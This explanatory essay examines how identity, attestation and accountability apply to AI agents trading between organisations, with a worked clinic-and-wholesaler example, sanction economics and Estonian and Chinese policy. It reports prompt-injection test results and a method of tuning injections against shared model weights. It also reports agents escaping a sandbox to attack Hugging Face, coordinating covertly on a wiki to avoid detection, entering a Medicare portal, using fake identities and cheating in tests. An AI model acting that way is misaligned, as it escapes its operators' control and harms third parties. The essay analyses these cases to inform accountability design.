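Even a sound model in a careful set-up reads text that other people wrote, and that text can contain instructions meant to hijack it. In Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 prompt injections, the model behind every agent that followed an injected instruction was correctly identified, so verifying its identity would not have prevented these failures.

One of OpenAI's tests is closer to a conversation between two companies' agents. While doing a browsing task, the agent could reach a message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or posted on the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke failures, so the difference between the two models is more informative than the 52% figure.

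The shared weights that let the clinic use others' test results also let an attacker reuse an attack. The attacker can try different texts on Sol through its own access until one succeeds, then send that text to every agent that an attestation identifies as running Sol.

### Attesting the whole configuration

A defender of attestations can accept all of this and reply that the attestation covered too little. Marlow's hardware report could include hashes of the system prompt, tool list, surrounding software and settings, and the clinic would then look up tests of that exact combination. This is a strong reply, because it would have separated the 62.7% case from the 99.9% case, and the 38.0% case from the 7.4% case.

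But few exact combinations will have a track record. Twenty optional tools can make 2²⁰ different tool sets, more than a million, even before counting differences in prompts. Each edit also resets the number of tests to zero. In the earlier example, 500 faultless test orders supported a failure rate below about 0.6%. If Marlow had edited the prompt after every 50 orders, the current version would have a record of only 50, which would support a rate below about 5.8%.

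Models also change quickly. AISI's results for Astra came out at the end of September 2026. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was on general release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI published results for that version on 1 December, but the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) measured whether models could break into a simulated network, not whether they stayed within their instructions. OpenAI also said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. The newer results therefore don't update the 29.2% figure, and they may not describe the product that operators can buy.

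It might be better to attest one feature of the configuration. The confirmation policy reduced unauthorised transactions on all four of OpenAI's models, which is some evidence that its effect carries over from one model to another. A statement that the prompt contains this policy could then be useful even if nobody had tested Marlow's exact set-up. But someone has to read the whole prompt, because another line might say that approval from any supplier counts as the user's approval.

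Marlow won't want to show the clinic its prompt, and the tool list might reveal its suppliers. An auditor could read both in confidence and sign a statement that the policy is there and nothing contradicts it. Alternatively, an attested guardrail could enforce the confirmation step outside the model. Either arrangement keeps the prompt and tool list private, but the clinic also has to trust the auditor or the guardrail.

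None of these measures covers text that arrives after the agent starts. A hash of the prompt leaves out the clinic's order, the reply from the stock database and a rival's email, which all come later. Software can hash each input as it arrives, which helps to reconstruct events, but nobody can test the agent in advance on a message that doesn't exist yet. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that an agent can take a series of steps that are each within its authority and still produce a result that nobody approved. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes collecting signed records of a task from all the organisations involved, but the proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

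### Rules that the evidence supports

Some role rules still hold, but they are narrower than the clinic's original rule. The influence values in the table are judgements on FIRE's scale from 0 to 1.

| Possible rule | Evidence | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Models from well-known developers stay within scope | Rates from 0% to 60% within one developer | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra stays within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI and OpenAI disagree | Close to 0 |
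| GPT-6 Astra resists injected instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's and OpenAI's tests agree | About 0.2 |
| Agents with an attested confirmation policy make fewer unauthorised purchases | Same direction on four models, one developer's tests | About 0.2 |
| Agents that run GPT-5.6 Sol deliver what they promise | None of these tests measured delivery | 0 |

Each rule should specify the exact version and expire when the operator changes it. The expected values should also stay well below +1. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating (reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means) attempted it.

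The clinic's original rule gave agents with an attested model from a well-known developer a value of 0.5 for delivery and an influence of 0.6. Nothing above justifies either number. If the clinic deletes the rule, Marlow's role trust for delivery falls from 0.4 to the 0.2 it gets as a registered wholesaler. If the clinic suspects that a capable model at least makes fewer mistakes with orders, it could keep the rule with an influence of 0.1, and role trust would be about 0.28.

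Giving a rule low influence limits its effect only when other rules also apply. If Marlow weren't a registered wholesaler, only the model rule would apply, and the weighted average would be that rule's 0.5, however small its influence. The clinic would also have to set a low reliability for role trust as a whole. Otherwise a seller that can show only which model it runs would score higher than a registered wholesaler running the same model.

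## Identity as a means of holding someone accountable

Knowing who operates an agent can be useful even if it doesn't help predict how the agent will behave. A car's number plate helps the police find the owner after a crash, but it doesn't show how well anyone drives. If Marlow takes the clinic's money and sends no gloves, the clinic can use Marlow's operator credential to work out whom to report, sue and avoid next time.

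This argument covers three separate benefits. Deterrence starts before the deal and works if Marlow delivers to avoid the consequences of not delivering. Compensation means somebody pays the clinic back after a loss. Incident response means stopping an agent while it is still doing damage, before anyone has worked out who is to blame.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user's agent that malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading web services. Each service can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can still use other services. If the services all see the same ID, they can report the agent to the same operator, who can shut it down and tell its user. Nobody has to prove fault, but the operator does have to respond to the reports.

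A credential can provide one of these benefits without the others. A bankrupt operator can switch off its agent but can't refund anyone. An insurer can compensate the clinic, but that doesn't deter fraud if the fraudster keeps the money.

### When misconduct pays

Suppose an operator gains *g* from misconduct. With probability *q*, someone traces and sanctions it, and it then loses *s*. Leaving conscience aside, misconduct pays when

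g > q × s

If cheating gains an operator £100 and the sanction is £1,000, the operator breaks even on average when the probability of being sanctioned, q, is 0.10. At q = 0.05, the expected loss is £50, so cheating leaves the operator £50 better off. At q = 0.30, the expected loss is £300, so cheating leaves it £200 worse off.

A credential affects only part of q, because someone also has to notice the misconduct and impose the sanction. Suppose victims notice half of all cases, and courts or platforms sanction 60% of the operators they can identify. If a is the chance of identifying the operator, then

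q = 0.5 × a × 0.6 = 0.3a

If victims can identify one operator in six without credentials, q is 0.05. A perfect credential raises a to 1, which raises q to at most 0.30. These numbers are invented, but every real system has a ceiling like this. If victims noticed only one case in ten, perfect identification would give a q of 0.06, and misconduct worth £100 would still be profitable. Ruth, whose shopping agent overpaid by $30 because of hidden text on a shop's page, would probably never notice.

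The sanction also depends on who or what the name can be traced to. If the operator can replace a disgraced identity for £20, a ban makes it lose only that £20 and any good reputation the old name had. For a fraudster with no reputation to lose, the expected loss at q = 0.30 is £6, and even certain detection wouldn't deter it. A court judgment is harder to escape because it applies to the company or person behind the name, who still owes the money after the agent gets a new name.

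### What cheap names cost everyone else

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how free name changes affect a whole community. Players meet at random, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can look up how each name's holder has played before, and in every round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

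When names are permanent, nearly everyone can cooperate as long as players follow a rule of cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This stops working if players can change names freely, because an offender can come back as a newcomer with a clean record.

The community can fix this by treating newcomers badly, so that starting again is expensive. Suppose a tenth of the players in a large community are new each round, and veterans cheat the newcomers they meet with probability d. A veteran who breaks the rules gains 1 immediately, since he gets 2 instead of 1. He has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, now under a new name. Nine times in ten he then meets a veteran, which costs him 2d on average, because a veteran who cheats him leaves him with −1 instead of 1. One time in ten he meets a newcomer, whom he could have cheated under his old name for an average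 gain of d. Breaking the rules therefore stops paying when

0.9 × (0.9 × 2d + 0.1 × d) ≥ 1

This requires d to be at least 0.58, so veterans have to cheat newcomers more than half the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. The average loss is modest, about half a unit over a ten-round stay in which full cooperation would earn ten, but honest newcomers bear it even though they haven't cheated anyone.

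Newcomers to real markets face similar dues. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that traders of Magic cards expect a partner without a reputation to mail his card first. Marlow's 10% discount looks like a newcomer's dues, but Marlow also wants the clinic to pay in advance, which puts the risk on the buyer. The clinic could reasonably accept the discount and ask Marlow to ship first. If Marlow doesn't trust the clinic either, an escrow service could hold the payment until the gloves arrive, for a fee.

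A registration fee could replace the dues, but it is hard to set when some participants are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor players feel the full cost of a fee and wealthy players feel a hundredth of it. The average stay is ten rounds, so a poor player can earn at most about 10 and won't pay more than that to join. To stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1 and registering again, the fee would have to exceed 100. A fee high enough to deter large fraudsters would therefore shut out small honest sellers.

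### One operator with many names

When names are easy to get, an operator can also hold several identities at once, as in the Sybil attacks on ERC-8004's registries. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed how hard these attacks are to prevent without a central authority that checks who is behind each name.

One approach is to make every identity solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. An operator with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. The checker also has to test everyone at the same time, since otherwise one computer can solve the puzzle for one identity after another. The clinic can't test every wholesaler in the world at once.

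Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the clinic accepts any seller that three accepted sellers recommend, a fraudster who gets three names accepted can use them to get any number of others accepted.

That leaves an authority that issues one identity to each party. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method of guaranteeing this, and that in practice someone has to check applicants manually or in person, which can be slow and costly. The authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. Limiting each company to one identity may not be enough, because one person can own ten companies. To stop banned operators from returning, a register would have to record who controls each company.

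### What a credential would have changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on 20 July. The research organisation METR found that 1,200 agents had worked together and 700 of them had joined the attack, according to a summary of its report in ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes and responsibility will stay with humans*.

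A credential visible in Hugging Face's records might have saved those four days. But the agents were doing an exercise that wasn't supposed to give them internet access, so they had no need for a credential to show outsiders. An agent that is breaking in also has no reason to identify itself. An operator could address this by having its network sign every outgoing request instead of leaving that to the agent. That works for the routes to the internet that the operator knows about, but these agents had found one that OpenAI hadn't intended them to use.

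Network signatures might have helped more in a less dramatic case. According to ERR News, a group called Nightingale Collective claims that OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a wiki for German programmers, as a message board in May. They reportedly made 15,000 edits and exchanged tips on avoiding detection. OpenAI said it couldn't give a substantive response because it hadn't received the report. If each edit had carried OpenAI's signature, the wiki's volunteers could have complained after the first few hundred.

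In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. If the portal had required and recorded operator credentials, its administrators could have identified the operator, but only after noticing the entry. A rule that operators must report such incidents within a few days of discovering them would address the delay more directly, and it would work even if the agent had shown no credential.

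In AISI's test runs, agents used fake identities. A website that requires credentials only from agents can't stop an agent that claims to be a person. The site would have to check its human visitors too, which is a much bigger demand. Tracing the operator would also have achieved little, since AISI was running the tests itself.

None of these operators weighed a gain of £100 against a possible fine and chose misconduct. The agents did things their operators hadn't asked for, and a fine for OpenAI isn't a loss to an agent. Sanctions can still affect how carefully an operator contains its agents. Suppose safeguards cost c and reduce the chance of an incident from p₁ to p₂. They are worth buying if

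c < (p₁ − p₂) × q × s

Suppose the safeguards cost £20 and cut the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%, with a sanction of £1,000 as before. At q = 0.05 they reduce the operator's expected sanction by £4, so it won't buy them. At q = 0.30 they reduce it by £24, so it will. Traceability can therefore improve containment, provided the operator knows which safeguards work, but it can't help if nobody foresaw the escape route.

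### Operators who can't pay

A fraudulent wholesaler may have little to lose. If it has only £200, a £1,000 judgment costs it at most £200. At q = 0.30 the expected loss is then at most £60, so misconduct worth £100 is profitable again. A fraudster could also pay someone else to register the company. The clinic would then trace the credential to a real person at a real address who had no money, and the organiser could recruit someone else.

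A bond deals with both problems because the operator puts up the money in advance. With a £400 bond and q = 0.30, the expected loss is £120, which is more than the £100 gain. A new identity needs a new bond, so changing names doesn't help. An honest operator gets its £400 back, so if it borrows that money at 5%, the bond costs it £20 a year.

The bond has to grow with the business, though. If Marlow collects advance payments from forty clinics before any of them complains, it could gain £4,000 and forfeit £400. A bond that covers all undelivered orders would prevent this, but someone would have to track them. Someone also has to decide when Marlow has forfeited the money. Friedman and Resnick regard this as the weakness of bonds compared with entry fees, which don't need a central authority to judge anyone's conduct.

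Insurance spreads the cost, so a small seller can offer protection without setting aside cash. But it also reduces the seller's own loss and so weakens its incentive to behave well, which economists call moral hazard. If a policy pays 90% of a £1,000 claim, the seller loses only £100, and at q = 0.30 its expected loss is £30. Insurers can respond by inspecting sellers, charging more after a claim and refusing to cover deliberate fraud. Excluding fraud makes sense for the insurer, but it leaves the clinic uninsured in the case it fears most. The insurer could instead pay the clinic first and then recover the money from Marlow. Insurers also need sellers to have durable identities, since otherwise a seller with a bad record can apply again under a new name.

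Stolen credentials create the opposite problem, in which the operator can pay but did nothing wrong. If a thief uses Marlow's private key to take orders, the evidence points to Marlow. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people without the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive.

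An operator might also lend its ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that the risk of lasting damage to the ID's reputation may discourage this, but that risk matters least for an ID that cost £20 and has no reputation yet.

### Developer, operator or user

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face attack, which made responsibility simpler to assign. Marlow runs a model that somebody else trained, so if its agent promises gloves that don't exist, the cause could be Marlow's instructions, a model error or a wrong number in the stock database. An attested record of the prompt and model version would help distinguish these causes. If the prompt was "always say we have it", Marlow is at fault. If it was "quote only stock we hold" and the database was correct, the developer would need to explain the error.

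The clinic shouldn't have to settle this before it gets its money back. Marlow chose the model, wrote the instructions and took the payment, so it makes sense for the clinic to claim against Marlow and for Marlow to claim against the developer. But if Marlow's contract rules out claims against the developer, Marlow, a small wholesaler, pays for a fault it can't repair, and the developer has little financial reason to repair it. Whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply should bear some of the loss.

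Responsibility gets harder to assign as more agents join a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how an agent may pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, without considering whether it makes sense. A small misunderstanding can then travel down a long chain of agents without anyone questioning it. The paper calls for stricter "liability firebreaks" when an action can't be undone, such as a financial trade or the deletion of a database. At a firebreak, one party would have to accept responsibility for what follows or stop the task.

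Even with a name and a clear fault, the clinic needs to know which law applies and where to complain. If Marlow is abroad, suing over a few boxes of gloves may cost more than the gloves. The American Arbitration Association has introduced the Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents find and verify the legal terms of a deal and how to resolve disputes. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Google and IBM are among its backers. The protocol could make compensation more practical for small deals, if sellers agree to be bound by the result and have the money to pay.

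### Accountability without a real name

People can have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support forums for people with AIDS, which couldn't function without some anonymity. The same concern applies if Ruth asks an agent to search such a forum. Chan and colleagues point out that websites could record an agent's ID wherever it appears, much as cookies track people now, and that a long-running agent's history could reveal a great deal about its user. Hackers could steal an operator's list of users, or a government could demand it. Services might also rank people by traits that correlate with fraud and unfairly refuse some of them. A person who runs an agent on their own computer, with no company to issue an ID, might be unable to use those services.

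Choi (2012) replies to the privacy objection in *The Anonymous Internet*. He argues that if society insists on enforcing its rules online, limiting anonymity is better than placing heavier restrictions on what the technology can do. For agents, this could mean allowing a named agent to buy a plane ticket when the airline would otherwise block all agents. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Choi treats a real name as the only way to hold someone accountable.

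Ford and Strauss (2008) dispute that premise, arguing that accountability usually fails because people can throw their online identities away, not because those identities are anonymous. Their proposed remedy includes "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person so that each can receive one online persona. Moore (2018) makes a similar distinction, noting that a durable identity has to be stable within a particular setting but needn't be a real name.

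Friedman and Resnick show how a register can issue such an identity without learning which one a person received. In their analogy, Ruth seals a letter naming her new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The register confirms that she hasn't already had a pseudonym for this forum, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the register's signature onto the letter.

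With RSA, a random number replaces the envelope. Let the register have the toy key used earlier (public key 33 and 3, private key 7), and let the hash of Ruth's new public key be 4. She picks the number 5 to hide it:

4 × 5³ mod 33 = 5 (what Ruth sends)  
5⁷ mod 33 = 14 (what the register returns)  
14 × 20 mod 33 = 16 (what Ruth keeps)

Multiplying by 20 undoes the 5, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. The result, 16, is the register's ordinary signature on 4, but the register has seen only 5 and 14. If Ruth used the pseudonym immediately, the register could guess that the newest name on the forum belongs to the latest applicant, so she should wait a while.

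If Ruth's agent abuses the forum, the forum can ban the pseudonym, and she can't get another one there. That gives her a reason to keep the agent under control. But nobody can make her compensate a victim, because nobody can find her, even through the register.

Compensation requires that someone be able to identify the holder of a pseudonym after harm occurs. The register could keep a sealed record of who holds each pseudonym and reveal a name only when a court orders it. Group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, provide a similar mechanism through cryptography. Anyone can check that some member of a group signed a message, but only a designated authority can find out which member.

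Two bodies can share the power to open a record so that neither can open it alone. Suppose Ruth's identity number is 482. The register picks a random number below 1,000, say 317, gives it to a court and gives the remaining 165 to a privacy regulator. The two shares add up to 482, but if sums wrap round at 1,000, either share alone is consistent with every possible identity number. Ruth still has to trust the register to delete the original and the two bodies not to collude. In a country where the government controls both, splitting the number protects her very little.

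For the clinic's order, a sealed identity combined with a bond could work nearly as well as a public identity. The clinic could claim the bond without knowing who owns Marlow, and a court could identify the owner if the loss exceeded the bond. But a wholesaler has less need for secrecy than a patient does, so the clinic could reasonably ask Marlow for its name.

### What governments require and plan

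Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act concerns telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues note that people who know this may still not know which system it is, let alone whom to pursue if it harms them.

China has announced its first national standard for connecting AI agents, "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". Biometric Update, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that it has seven sub-standards and a unified identity management framework for all AI agents. The plan is also meant to let companies plug in standard agent components, so identity serves to make agents work together as well as to make them traceable. A single national framework could prevent many of the problems with names that are easy to replace, but it would also concentrate the records that privacy critics worry about.

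Estonia's plan to give AI agents digital identities has changed considerably since the government announced it in June 2026. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) described "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations. A user could limit an agent to viewing data, for example, or let it make payments up to a fixed limit. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

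By August the discussion had moved away from giving each agent an identity. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account of the public debate, describes a machine identity for each person, with a number in the same format as Estonia's personal codes but from a separate series. Any number of agents could act through it, and the person could replace the software and keep the same number. Ilves compares this to an Estonian accountant, who files a client's taxes under her own identity and with limited rights, so the tax office knows she isn't the client.

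Anni Lehari, who leads the state's project on agents, told ERR News that agents won't receive personal identification codes and that the original announcement was a communications tactic. If an agent obtains a building permit and something goes wrong, the person it acted for is ultimately responsible, so officials have someone to contact. This arrangement may be hard on a user whose agent followed instructions hidden in a web page, unless the user can recover the loss from the operator.

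The resulting bill would let a person register an "agent code" in a central database, where others could check whose agent they were dealing with. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes a version that would start with one agent per person. A single code that a person can't replace would come close to Friedman and Resnick's durable identifier, though without the anonymity.

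Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, submitted 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also authenticate itself as securely as people do with their ID cards. A code that anyone can copy would let a thief's agent pose as Ruth's, and officials would then contact Ruth. Ats Albre, president of Estonia's IT and telecommunications association, asked who is liable when an agent submits a user's data to the authorities, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*. He thinks ultimate responsibility should remain with the person.

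*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November 2026. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости, the bill is meant to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and link the agent's actions to a specific person. It would need parliament's approval to become law. In the version ERR News described, companies can't register agents at first, so an Estonian wholesaler like Marlow couldn't get a code for its selling agent.
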